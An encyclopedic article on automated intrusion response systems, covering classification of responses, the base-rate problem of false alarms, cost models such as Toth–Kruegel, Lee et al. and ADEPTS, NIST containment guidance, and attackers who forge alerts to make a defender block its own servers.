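# Automated intrusion response, the damage it can do to its own side, and permission for AI agents to act on live systems

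## What intrusion response is and how it is classified

Intrusion response is what the defender of a computer or network does after detecting an attack. The defender may warn an administrator, block a network address, cut an infected machine off from its neighbours, delete a malicious file or restore a damaged one. For more than 25 years, researchers have studied which of these steps software should be allowed to take by itself. Attacks often move faster than the people who watch for them, which is a reason to let software act. But a response can also do harm. Blocking an address shuts out everyone who shares it, and isolating a server stops every service that runs on it. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. Companies now let some of these agents change live systems, which has raised the question again.

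### One alert, from detection to action

Suppose that late one evening a computer in a company's accounts department tries to connect to several hundred other machines within a minute. The company runs an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that monitors hosts or networks and raises an alert when activity looks like an attack. The burst of connections matches a pattern typical of worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, so the IDS raises an alert containing little more than a time, an address and the name of the pattern.

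Someone now has to judge whether the alert indicates an attack. A worm could have made the connections, but so could a newly installed program that takes an inventory of the company's equipment. In that case the alert is a false positive, meaning that harmless activity set it off. If someone is on duty, they could look at the machine and find out.

An intrusion response system (IRS) is software that selects, and sometimes carries out, the defender's reaction to an alert. It might only send a text message, or it might take a remediation action, which is a change to a live system meant to contain an attack or repair a fault. Disconnecting the accounts computer is a remediation action. It may save several hundred machines if a worm caused the alert, but if the cause was the inventory program, it may stop the overnight payroll run. The company has then suffered self-inflicted damage, a loss of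 service or data that its own response caused. How much this matters depends partly on rollback, which means undoing a response and returning the system to its earlier state. Reconnecting the computer takes a moment but doesn't undo the missed payroll run, and a deleted file can be restored only if somebody kept a copy.

### The taxonomy of Stakhanova, Basu and Wong

*A Taxonomy of Intrusion Response Systems* (2007), by Natalia Stakhanova, Samik Basu and Johnny Wong, first divides responses into passive and active. Passive responses inform people or gather evidence without trying to limit the damage, while active responses change the system to limit it. The paper's list of common responses is roughly as follows.

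| Kind of response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Passive, informing people | send an alarm; write a report on the attack |
| Passive, gathering evidence | start an additional IDS; switch on extra logging; start analysis tools; back up files that the attacker has tampered with; trace a connection to learn where it comes from |
| Active, on one machine | deny access to a file; delete a tampered file or restore it from backup; disable a user account; stop or restart a process; delay a program's requests to the operating system; shut down a service or the whole machine |
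| Active, on the network | add firewall rules; block an address, a port or a connection; isolate the attacker; set up a decoy |

For a long time, most products offered only the responses in the upper half of this table. Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, surveyed 20 detection systems, and Stakhanova and colleagues counted 17 of them that offered only passive response.

Passive responses can still affect the system, however. Extra logging writes to disk and takes processor time, and a full disk can stop a service. Backing up a tampered file creates another copy of something that may be malicious. A second IDS competes for memory with the programs it protects. The taxonomy sorts responses by purpose, so it counts a response as passive if it does not aim to limit damage, even if it changes the system. An operator who permits software to take "passive steps only" has still given it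 permission to write to the disk and start programs.

The next division is by level of automation. A notification system reports the attack and leaves everything else to the administrator. A manual response system offers the administrator a prepared set of responses to choose from and launch. An automatic response system uses its own decision procedure to choose a response and carry it out. If a machine in the accounts department were attacked, the first system would send the administrator a message, the second would add a button to disconnect the machine, and the third would disconnect it without waiting for the administrator.

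Stakhanova and colleagues then describe automatic systems by four further properties.

*Ability to adjust.* A static system selects responses the same way until an administrator updates it. An adaptive system changes how it selects them during an attack. It may, for instance, start more detectors or stop using a response that has just failed.

*Timing.* A proactive system acts on a prediction, before the attack has done its damage. A delayed system waits for confirmation, such as a full match between the observed activity and a known attack. Waiting gives the attacker time and leaves more to repair, but acting early relies on weaker evidence, so more actions will affect harmless activity.

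*Cooperation.* An autonomous system handles an intrusion alone, at the place where the IDS detected it. Cooperative systems work together, as when a detector on one machine has a firewall elsewhere block the source. In writing about AI, "autonomous" usually means independent of people, but here it means only independent of other response systems.

A system's selection method is the property that matters most for self-inflicted damage. Static mapping uses a fixed table that assigns one response to each kind of alert, such as disconnecting any machine that shows a worm pattern. The table is easy to build and check, but it ignores whether the machine is a spare laptop or the payroll server, and an attacker who can guess its contents can trigger a chosen response with a forged alert. Dynamic mapping selects a response based on the circumstances of the attack, such as its severity and the detector's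 confidence. Cost-sensitive response weighs the damage a response prevents against the disruption it causes, and so may leave the payroll server connected until morning.

The term "static" is easy to confuse because it describes both how a system maps attacks to responses and its ability to adjust. A system with dynamic mapping can treat a severe attack differently from a mild one and still be static in its ability to adjust, because its rule for weighing severity never changes during an attack.

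Of the 15 response systems that Stakhanova and colleagues tabulated in 2007, only four are cost-sensitive, meaning they weigh a response's downsides for the defender before choosing it. Only two are adaptive, meaning they revise their selection method during an attack. Most of the 15 were research designs by people who had thought harder about response than most vendors had.

Later papers kept the basic classification but refined how it treats cost. *A closer look at Intrusion Detection System for web applications* (2018) still divides responses into passive and active, and selection into static and dynamic mapping. *REACT* (2024), which describes a response system for vehicles, distinguishes three kinds of cost model. The first gives every response a fixed cost, the second computes the cost with a fixed formula that leaves some room for adjustment, and the third recalculates the cost from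 real-time data. *REACT* treats the fixed formula as a fair compromise for the small computers in cars, even though the true costs may drift from the formula's results.

The inputs to all of these models are hard to estimate. *Survivor* (2019), a response and recovery design for ordinary operating systems, rates costs with words such as "low" and "high". Money values would require an accurate price for each asset and a history of past intrusions, and *Survivor* assumes that a defender has neither. It acknowledges that verbal ratings are prone to bias and inaccuracy. A cost-sensitive system therefore often compares one person's estimate with another's, although a fixed table does not compare costs at all.

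### Why most alerts can be false

All these selection methods start from an alert, which may be wrong. How often alerts are wrong depends less on the detector's quality than one would expect. Axelsson worked this out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and about two dozen users.

He estimates that such a site, with thorough logging, produces about 1,000,000 log records a day. An average intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so he groups the records into 100,000 events of ten each. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting one event. The base rate, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event belongs to an intrusion, is then 2 in 100,000, or 0.00002.

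A detector has two error characteristics. Its detection rate is the share of intrusions that set off an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. The defender wants to know something else, namely the share of alarms that are real. Bayes' theorem connects the three. Writing I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ [ P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I) ]

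If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, the numerator is 0.00002 and the denominator is 0.00002 plus roughly 0.00001, so about two alarms in three are real. The first three rows below are Axelsson's cases. The last row applies the same formula to a detector that most people would call 99% accurate.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
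|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 2% |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | about 0.2% |

Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% hardly changes the last column, but changing the false alarm rate affects it enormously. This is because there are 99,998 harmless events a day, each with a small chance of setting off an alarm, and only two intrusions. People who hear "99% accurate" and conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real are ignoring how rare intrusions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

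Axelsson compared the required false alarm rate with three published evaluations of real detectors. Several detectors had rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so at his imaginary site between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. Anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, did worst. Signature detection, which looks for patterns of known attacks, did better, and the best performer in a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to the required rate. However, that test used simulated traffic, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new, and US export restrictions kept Axelsson from examining the data.

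Axelsson acknowledges that his inputs are assumptions. A site under heavier attack has a higher base rate, so a larger share of its alarms are real. For convenience, he groups ten records into an event and treats every intrusion as equally easy to detect. The detectors he examined are more than 25 years old. None of this changes the formula, and Axelsson expected the ratio to get worse over time, because faster computers produce more log records and he saw no reason for intrusions to increase as quickly.

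Axelsson worried about human operators. He cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most would have lost faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false, though he knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection. An operator who has stopped believing the alarms ignores the real ones too. An automatic response system keeps acting on alarms however many are false. If the detector in the third row triggers a "block the source" response, the site will interrupt harmless activity about 100 times a day to stop two intrusions. A false alarm that would have taken an operator some minutes to check now denies a user the service.

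*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma that acting on every signal is expensive because of false alarms, but ignoring the signals makes the IDS useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, under which the defender waits before acting on a signal. In the terms of the 2007 taxonomy, this is delayed response, with a delay that can be calculated. The drawback is that a real attacker can act during the delay.

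### Should a person pull the trigger?

Researchers have wanted intrusion response to work without people almost since the field began. In an earlier version of his article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) traces this ambition to two papers from 1988, which proposed combining the main detection methods into a system that people could trust to respond unsupervised. According to those papers, much research was needed first, and Axelsson adds in a footnote that much was still needed eleven years later.

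Stakhanova and colleagues also want a response system reliable enough to run without human intervention, because human supervision delays the response to an attack. They want it to be proactive, adaptable and cost-sensitive as well. They acknowledge that new kinds of attack may make complete automation unattainable in practice. Of the 15 systems in their table, only two were adaptive and four were cost-sensitive, so at most two could have met all of these requirements.

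*Operational Characteristics of an Automated Intrusion Response System* takes a similar approach but pays more attention to mistakes. It describes a prototype that chooses responses autonomously, if possible with no administrator involved at the time. The prototype tries to limit the harm from false alarms by considering context, such as which applications are running and which account is in use. Context makes the judgement better informed. In the accounts department, for example, a list of newly installed programs might have settled the matter. But the arithmetic above shows how much better the judgement has to become before most responses hit real attacks.

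A well-known figure supports responding to intrusions quickly. In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences* (1999), Cohen ran millions of simulated attacks and varied, among other things, how fast the defender detects and reacts. In *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (2002), Thomas Toth and Christopher Kruegel, who devised a cost model for responses, cite his result that an attacker with ten undisturbed hours succeeds 80% of the time.

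The figure comes from a model, and its size depends on what Cohen assumed about attackers and defenders. Because it concerns delays of hours, it is a strong argument against leaving an alert unread overnight, but a much weaker one against having a person confirm an alert within minutes, which is the pace organisations aim for when someone is on call. The 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests that a caller who gets no response should first repeat the original contact, then wait perhaps 15 minutes before taking the matter to a higher level, such as the team's manager. Only attacks that finish in less time than that would rule out a human trigger altogether.

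Worms are such attacks, and Chari, Govindavajhala and colleagues (2004) start from them in *Elix0r*, an IBM research report. They cite the Blaster worm, which infected about 300,000 machines through a Windows flaw that was public knowledge before the worm appeared. They write that manual response is often too slow, and that administrators who improvise under pressure make errors and overreact, cutting connections and stopping servers that the attack never touched. Human responders therefore also damage their own side, and a fair comparison with automated response has to count that damage.

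They conclude that software should do as much of the analysis and execution as possible, but that "the trigger for automated response must be manual" because intrusion detection systems have a high false positive rate.

Elix0r, the system they designed on this principle, works in steps:

1. An operator decides that an attack is real and describes the kind of machine it affects. For Blaster this would be "Windows 2000 or XP machines running the DCOM RPC service". Chari and colleagues call this description a target class signature, and the operator can narrow it as more becomes known.
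2. The software finds the matching machines on a map of the network. The map records which machines use which services, and each of these links has a value that reflects its importance to the business.
3. The software looks for the cheapest set of actions that contains the attack. In a number of cases this is a standard problem in graph theory, the minimum cut: find the least valuable set of links whose removal separates the infected and suspect machines from the vulnerable ones.
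4. The software carries out the actions, for instance by changing the filters on a router, stopping a service or switching off a network port.

The search has to account for devices that can't block traffic selectively. Some switches can filter one kind of traffic to one machine, but others can only turn off the whole port, which also takes down every other service on it. Chari and colleagues count this collateral loss as a secondary cost of the response.

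The operator's decision comes first and takes time, which is a problem for a design that uses fast worms as its example. To reduce the delay, Elix0r can simulate attacks on valuable and well-managed parts of a network and work out response plans in advance, so that only the execution remains once the operator approves. This shortens everything except the interval between the first alert and the operator's decision. Against a worm that spreads across a network in minutes, that interval could decide the outcome. In 2004 Chari and colleagues were still prototyping the response platform, so their proposal was based on reasoning rather than a record of use.

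Their design also exposes a gap in the taxonomy. Stakhanova and colleagues treat automation as one scale running from notification through manual to automatic response. In Elix0r, a person judges whether the attack is real, and software chooses the response and carries it out. In the taxonomy's manual systems, the person also chooses the response. Elix0r's human trigger guards against false positives, which Axelsson's arithmetic predicts will be numerous, but not against a bad choice of response to a real attack. To avoid that error, the defender depends on the software's map of the network and on the values someone assigned to it.

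### Containment that makes things worse

A standard response to a correct alert can still cause damage. In an example from NIST's 2012 guide, an attacker has planted a program on a machine that regularly pings another host, that is, sends it a short message and waits for a reply. When the incident handler disconnects the machine from the network, the next ping fails, and the program overwrites or encrypts everything on the machine's hard drive. The guide warns handlers not to assume that disconnecting a host has prevented further damage to it.

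The same guide's criteria for choosing a containment strategy include service availability, potential damage, the preservation of evidence, the resources needed, and the effectiveness and duration of the measure. It recommends deciding on strategies in advance for each major type of incident. It also calls delayed containment dangerous, because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems.

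In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which omits the ping example and its warning. The omission is not a retraction, since the new edition dropped much practical detail in favour of general recommendations. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response change so often, and vary so much between technologies and organisations, that a single static publication can no longer keep up. The new edition keeps the warning about deliberately delaying containment. However, it no longer names service availability among the criteria for containment, and its explicit advice to consider operational disruption now concerns the start of recovery. Readers who have only the 2025 edition will therefore have to infer the danger of containment itself from more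 general advice.

The new edition suggests that organisations consider letting security tools perform some containment actions automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network for repair, and halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). It suggests the same for outside parties such as internet and cloud providers, which might act automatically against large floods of traffic. It also recommends that incident handlers be able to select and perform containment actions by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automatic ones. Chari and colleagues wanted to reserve the trigger for people, but under the new edition organisations can choose to automate it for some actions.

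Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may have the authority to decide on high-impact responses, such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. They expect an incident response policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They also expect a contract with a service provider to state what the provider may do on its own, including whether it may deactivate a service immediately to contain an incident.

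## The Toth–Kruegel model: pricing a response before taking it

An organisation can decide in advance who may shut down a server without knowing how much harm the shutdown would do. In 2002, Toth and Kruegel published a way to estimate that harm. Toth's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), sets out the model in detail. He objects that the response systems of the time contained no description of what the network was for, so a response could do more harm than the attack.

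### Services, users and what they need

The model contains resources, which are services that other machines rely on, such as a web server or a file server, and users, who are people or groups that depend on those services. An administrator enters the direct dependencies, for example that an employee called Anne needs the file server. The software then reads the network's routing tables and firewall rules to work out which gateways Anne's traffic has to cross. The file server is available to her only if a route exists, every machine along it lets the traffic through, and the service itself is running. A new firewall rule on one of those gateways can therefore cut Anne off, and the calculation will include her loss.

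Each entity that depends on others has a dependency tree, and the calculation runs from the bottom of the tree to the top:

1. Each leaf is a service. Its value is its current capability, from 0 (no service) to 1 (full service).
2. The software multiplies each branch by a weight that expresses how much the entity relies on it.
3. An OR node takes the larger of its two branches, because either service will do. An AND node adds its branches together.
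4. The value at the top is the entity's own capability, c(r).
5. The entity's penalty is p(r) = (1 − c(r)) × importance, where the administrator chooses the importance.
6. The sum of all penalties is the price of the network's current state.

To compare responses, the software adds each candidate to the model, computes the total and then removes the candidate. The IRS carries out the response with the lowest total.

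The name "AND" is a little misleading. If a web shop needs both a product database and a payment service, one would expect its capability to drop to 0 when either fails, but an AND node with weights of 0.5 each gives 0.5. Because the weights must produce a capability of 1 when everything works, no choice of weights makes both services indispensable. The node therefore describes Anne, who can do part of her job without the file server, more accurately than it describes the shop. Toth also rules out circular dependencies so that the software needs to evaluate each entity only once. If two services rely on each other, the administrator has to leave one of those dependencies out of the model.

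### Anne and the customers

In Toth's small example, an outer gateway connects a site to the internet. Subnet 98, a section of the network behind the gateway, contains a web server and two DNS servers, which translate names into numerical addresses. Subnet 101 contains a second web server and Anne's machine. The file server is in subnet 100, and traffic from the rest of the site reaches it only through subnet 101.

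Anne has an importance of 5,000. Her capability is 0.4 × (either DNS server) + 0.4 × (file server) + 0.2 × (the web server in subnet 101). The outside customers have an importance of 100,000 and need only one of the two web servers.

An IDS detects an attack from the internet on the file server, and the IRS finds two possible responses, 1-A and 1-B. Under 1-A, the gateway of subnet 101 blocks all traffic to subnet 100. Anne loses the file server, her capability falls to 0.6, and the penalty is 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000. Under 1-B, the outer gateway blocks traffic from outside the site into subnet 101. The customers lose one web server but still have the other, so the penalty is 0 and the IRS chooses 1-B.

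A second attack then targets subnet 98. The IRS finds only one response, 2-A, which makes the outer gateway block all traffic to that subnet. This cuts customers off from their remaining web server.

| Responses in force | What Anne loses | What the customers lose | Toth's total | Recomputed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-A | file server | nothing | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1-B | nothing | one web server | 0 | 0 |
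| 1-B and 2-A | both DNS servers | both web servers | 100,000 | 102,000 |
| 1-A and 2-A | file server and both DNS servers | one web server | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The recomputed totals are higher because 2-A blocks everyone, including Anne, whose traffic to the DNS servers crosses the same gateway. This adds 0.4 × 5,000 to both totals, which Toth leaves out. His conclusion still holds. The IRS picked the response that gave the lowest total at each step, and its final total was 98,000 higher than if it had chosen 1-A first.

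The penalties also leave out a difference in protection between 1-A and 1-B. Toth assumes that alternatives protect equally well, so only their side effects need comparing. But 1-B stops only traffic from outside the site, so an attacker who already controls a machine in subnet 101 can still reach the file server, which 1-A would prevent. Part of 1-A's penalty of 2,000 therefore comes from its better protection.

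### How fast the calculation runs

Toth tested a prototype on a model of 35 resources in five subnets, with dependency trees up to eight levels deep. He evaluated 13 response actions, with an average of about 2.5 alternatives each. Some involved as many as ten changes to firewall rules, user accounts or running processes. On a 550 MHz Pentium III, one complete evaluation took 0.915 milliseconds, fast enough to choose among a handful of responses during an attack.

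Avoiding the trap in the example takes much longer, because the software has to reconsider every earlier choice together with the new one. Toth's prototype needed 34.358 seconds to search 5,184 combinations. Each further attack multiplies the number of combinations by the number of possible responses to it. Ten more attacks with two possible responses each would make the search 1,024 times longer, or nearly ten hours on the same machine. A modern computer would be far faster, but a few more attacks would cancel out the speedup.

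Toth doesn't see this as much of a problem. He argues that the site is already safe, so the search can run afterwards and only make the network more usable. That is reasonable if the interim state is tolerable, but in his example customers would have no web server until the search had finished and a person or program had rolled back 1-B and installed 1-A.

These timings show that the software can quickly estimate the disruption a response would cause. The test did not measure whether those estimates are close to the disruption real users would suffer.

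### When a response is worth its price

The model ranks responses against one another and doesn't include doing nothing as an option. When the second attack arrives, 2-A is the only response available, so the IRS takes it, at a cost of 102,000. The model doesn't compare that cost with the damage the attack would have done, or account for the likelihood that there was an attack.

A short calculation brings both in. Let q be the probability that the attack is real, D the damage if nobody responds, D′ the damage that occurs despite the response, and C the disruption that the response causes. Then:

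- Doing nothing costs q × D on average.
- Responding costs q × D′ + C on average.
- Responding is cheaper if q × (D − D′) > C.

A response is worth taking only if the probability that the attack is real, multiplied by the damage the response averts (D − D′), exceeds the disruption it causes (C). The probability must therefore be greater than C / (D − D′).

If the accounts computer has a worm, the worm would do 50,000 euros of damage, or 10,000 if the company disconnects the machine (these figures are invented). Disconnecting it also means missing the payroll run, which would cost 2,000. The response prevents 40,000 euros of damage when the worm is real, so it is worth taking if the alert has more than a 5% chance of being real. With the best detector in Axelsson's base-rate calculation, about 66% of alarms are real, so the expected saving is 26,400 euros, far more than the 2,000 cost. With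 the detector whose alarms are real 2% of the time, the expected saving is only 800 euros, so the company loses an average of 1,200 each time it disconnects the machine.

Suppose instead that the software could block only the kind of connection the worm uses, at a cost of 100 euros in disruption, and avert the same damage. This would be worth doing at any probability above 0.25%, so even the poorer detector would be good enough. A defender who can't improve the detector can often look for a cheaper response.

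The disruption also depends on which responses are already in force. In Toth's example, adding 2-A increases disruption by 102,000 if 1-B is in place but by only 2,000 if 1-A is. If the second attack has a 66% chance of being real, 2-A would have to prevent about 155,000 in damage to be worthwhile in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. A table with one fixed disruption value for 2-A would be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

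Better detection raises q, which is one reason to design detection and response together. *Using Specification-Based Intrusion Detection for Automated Response* (Balepin, Maltsev and colleagues, 2003), which cites the Toth–Kruegel paper, joins automated response to a detector that flags departures from a written specification of how a program should behave. *A Semantic-Based Approach for Automated Response to Attacks*, a 2004 UC Davis project page, makes the bold claim that an informed response system will not cause "self-inflicted denial of service", and may even find the response that best balances stopping the attack against keeping essential services running. The page lists Karl Levitt, a co-author of the 2003 paper, as its contact.

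The second half of that claim is more plausible than the first. A system that follows the expected-cost rule perfectly will still disrupt harmless activity. If 66% of its alarms are real and it acts on all of them, about one response in three is a mistake, though acting may still be the right policy. The rule keeps the average loss down, but some users will still lose service needlessly.

Even when an attack is certain (q = 1), a response is worthwhile only if it averts more damage than the disruption it causes. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) extends this reasoning to a long series of attacks. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a system whose state changes partly by chance and partly through chosen actions. The paper concludes that even a defender with perfect detectors can do worse in the long run by responding during attacks.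 If attacks seldom succeed, or the countermeasures work poorly, the ongoing losses from defending can exceed the losses from an occasional breach.

### Lee and colleagues: a price for each kind of attack

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues give every kind of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale. The software responds only if the damage cost is at least as high as the response cost. Otherwise it just logs the attack.

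Their response cost covers the work of responding and any downtime for repairs. They add a penalty for false alarms, because an unnecessary response may interrupt legitimate activity. They suggest setting this penalty equal to the damage of a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable, because the effect on a user is much the same whether the defender or an attacker cuts the connection.

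The first three columns below give their attack categories and base costs. The last two show the results of applying the expected-cost rule to them, assuming, as Lee and colleagues do in their experiments, that the right response prevents all the damage. "Root access" means complete control of a machine, and a probe is an attempt to gather information about it.

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost | Lowest probability at which responding pays | The same, with the false-alarm penalty |
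|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root access, from an account on the machine | 100 | 40 | 40% | 54% |
| Root access, from elsewhere | 100 | 60 | 60% | 69% |
| User access, in a single event | 50 | 20 | 40% | 63% |
| User access, over several events | 50 | 40 | 80% | 88% |
| Denial of service, by crashing the system | 30 | 10 | 33% | 67% |
| Denial of service, by exhausting resources | 30 | 15 | 50% | 75% |
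| Fast probe | 2 | 5 | never | never |
| Slow, stealthy probe | 2 | 7 | never | never |

The probabilities are high. If only 2% of alarms were real, no response in the table would be worth taking. Yet Lee and colleagues' decision module would respond to all six of the more serious kinds of attack, because it compares the two costs as if the alarm were certain to be correct. Their cost model includes the cost of false alarms, but the decision module does not use that cost.

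The importance of the target does not affect the decision either. Lee and colleagues multiply the base damage by 5 for a firewall, 4 for a web server, 2 for a Unix workstation and 1 for a Windows one, and they propose the same multiplier for the response cost. A denial-of-service attack that crashes its target therefore has a damage cost of 150 and a response cost of 50 on a firewall, and 60 and 20 on a Unix workstation. Because the ratio is the same on every machine, the decision is in effect a static mapping from kinds of attack to "respond" or "log". The software will respond to that attack and only log a probe, whatever the target.

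Even so, the comparison reduced costs in a test. Lee and colleagues used data from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, recorded in a simulated military network, and trained their detection models on 80% of it and tested them on the other 20%. Ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 on their scale, and perfect detection combined with their response rule would have cost 24,046. Six detection models cost between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to every intrusion they predicted, and between 24,646 and 25,776 when they responded only if the damage cost was high enough. According to the table, the two policies differ only in how they treat probes, so the saving of about 2,500 in each case came from not responding to them.

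The most accurate of the six models did not have the lowest cost. It misclassified 0.085% of events and had a cost of 24,746, while another misclassified 0.122% and had a cost of 24,646, presumably because its mistakes were less costly. All six had error rates below 0.2%, but Axelsson's arithmetic implies that most of their alarms could still be false where attacks are rare. Lee and colleagues warn that their results hold for the mix of attacks in the test data and may not apply to other networks.

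### ADEPTS: ratings that change after a failure

An administrator's estimate of whether blocking an address will stop a certain attack may be wrong. Wu, Foo and colleagues (2005), in *Automated Adaptive Intrusion Containment in Systems of Interacting Services*, describe ADEPTS, a system that revises such estimates as it runs. They designed it for sites made up of many cooperating services and tested it on a mock online bookshop they built, with a bank and a warehouse attached.

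Where Toth maps what services and users need, ADEPTS has a map of what an attacker might achieve. One goal might be to run code on the web server, and a later one, which depends on it, to read the customer database. As alerts arrive, the software estimates which goals the attacker has probably reached and looks for responses that would block the way to the next. For each candidate it computes

response index = a × effectiveness − b × disruptiveness

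where the operator sets a and b. It takes the response with the highest index, or none if every index falls below a threshold. Unlike Toth's IRS, then, ADEPTS can decide to leave things alone.

If later alerts suggest that the attacker got past a response, the software lowers that response's effectiveness rating. If the response expires without further trouble, the rating goes up by a fixed percentage. Lowering the rating of a mild response that failed can lead the system to choose a harsher one. In an invented example with a and b both equal to 1, blocking an address has an effectiveness of 0.7 and a disruptiveness of 0.2, for an index of 0.5. Shutting down the web server has an effectiveness of 0.9 and a disruptiveness of 0.6, for an index of 0.3. ADEPTS blocks the address, the attacker switches to another one, and the effectiveness of blocking falls by 30% to 0.49. Its index is now 0.29,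 so the next time this attack occurs, ADEPTS shuts down the web server.

The way ratings rise is more worrying. If a false alarm leads ADEPTS to block a harmless customer, no attack follows, the block expires, and the software counts the response as a success. The rating also rises when an administrator lifts a response by hand, even if customer complaints were the reason. Wu and colleagues treat the disruptiveness rating as fixed information about the response, so the system can rate a response as more effective without ever recording the harm it does.

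Wu and colleagues do try to keep false alarms from getting that far. ADEPTS multiplies the confidence of each alert by one minus the estimated probability that it is false. It gives an alert less credibility if no others are near it in time or on the map of goals, or if past alerts from the same source also stood alone. This is sensible for attacks that take several steps, but it will tend to discount the first step of any attack, when a response would do the most good.

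The simplest precaution in ADEPTS may be the most useful. Every response has an expiry time, after which the software undoes it unless there are signs that the attack is continuing and the response is holding it back. Without expiry, blocks and shutdowns would pile up and gradually make the system unusable. Toth's software can also reconsider old responses, but only through its computationally intensive search.

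In a paper separate from their taxonomy, Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) combine the two approaches. Their system compares the harm a response would do with the damage the intrusion would do if left alone, acts before the attack is complete, and adjusts its choices based on which earlier responses succeeded.

### What someone has to supply

All these calculations depend on information that people have to provide, beginning with the map of the network. Toth's example has only five servers, an employee and a group of customers, but it still contains a mistake. His diagram puts Anne in subnet 101, while the accompanying listing gives her an address in subnet 100, next to the file server. If the listing were correct, 1-A would no longer separate her from her files, and the penalty of 2,000 would have to be recalculated. A missing dependency is worse than a wrong one, because the model then counts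 the damage as zero. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, discovered a hidden dependency of this kind in February 2025, when a single takedown stopped a whole storage service.

Toth reduces the work by having the software derive whatever it can from routing tables and firewall rules. These show the paths between machines, but not that the payroll run needs a certain computer at eleven at night. Toth notes that the importance of a resource may vary with the time of day, but it is a constant in his formula. Wu and colleagues generate their map of attack goals partly from databases of known vulnerabilities, but they drew up the description of their services by hand.

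The costs are even harder to set. Lee and colleagues report a view from the risk analysis literature that attempts to quantify everything are usually misleading, because some losses can't be expressed as money and probabilities. They recommend using relative magnitudes instead. For example, if an organisation has decided that probes don't deserve a response, and a probe has a damage cost of 2, they say it should give the response a higher cost, "say, 20". The cost model then doesn't inform the decision, because the organisation has chosen the number to fit a decision it had already made.

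Financial formulas have the same problem with their inputs. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (2014) examines an index called return on response investment. The index takes the reduction in the intrusion's impact, subtracts the operating cost of the response, and divides the result by the sum of the operating cost and the collateral damage. The paper finds the absolute size of the impacts difficult to estimate and suggests that ratios between them would be easier. If the operator does nothing, the operating cost and the collateral damage are both zero and the index is undefined, so an operator can use it to compare two responses but not to decide whether to respond at all.

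Coarse scales are a common way to avoid precise estimates. *REACT* rates the effect of a response on availability as 0, 1, 10 or 100, and *Survivor* uses only verbal ratings, partly because people are more likely to adopt a system that requires little work from them. A coarse rating can accurately reflect how little anyone knows. But when two responses are both rated 10, the choice between them has to depend on something other than the rating.

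Finally, someone has to write the list of responses. Toth's prototype covers changing firewall rules, disabling or enabling user accounts, and stopping or restarting processes. ADEPTS stores commands with slots for their arguments, which it fills from the alert. One such command drops incoming traffic from a given address to a given port. A finite list makes it possible to estimate in advance the damage each response would do to the defender's own system, but there is no estimate for an action outside the list.

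The list also has to cover unforeseen attacks. When an alert matches nothing on its map of goals, ADEPTS uses a fixed set of general responses that need very little information, such as killing a process, shutting down a service or restarting a machine. Blocking an attacker precisely requires knowing what the attacker is doing, so a defender is most likely to respond bluntly to the attacks it understands least.

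## Forged alerts: attackers who trigger the defender's response

An attacker can cause a false alert on purpose, a case that Axelsson's arithmetic and the cost models leave out. If a site always blocks the apparent source of a certain attack, anyone who can fake both the attack and its source can choose whom the site blocks. Stakhanova and colleagues cite this risk of denial of service as a weakness of static mapping, because its responses are predictable.

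A low false alarm rate does not protect against forged alerts, because a forger sends imitation attacks and a good detector will flag them every time. The forger will also look for the address whose loss would disrupt the site most.

### Blocking the wrong address

Every packet of data sent over the internet carries a source address, which the sender's computer fills in. The address is usually correct because the sender wants a reply, but an attacker who needs no reply can write in almost any address. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explains how this affects sites that respond automatically to attacks.

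The attacker sends packets that look like an attack and carry a forged source address, such as that of the site's DNS server. The IDS raises an alert with the DNS server listed as the source, and the IRS sets the router to drop all traffic from it. The site's users can no longer turn names into addresses, so the internet stops working for most of them. The attacker can do this without breaking into anything. An administrator who checks the alert will find the DNS server's address there, which makes the block look justified.

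How much damage a forger can do depends on the response. Some products of the time only closed the connection that seemed to carry the attack, so a forger could use them to cut off individual users, but seldom a whole site. Others changed the router's filters to shut out an address completely, which stops a real attacker more effectively but does more harm when the address is forged. A system that weighs the harm of each response has some defence, provided that someone has entered the dependency on the DNS server. Toth's software, for example, would rate blocking that server as very harmful and choose a less harmful response if it had one.

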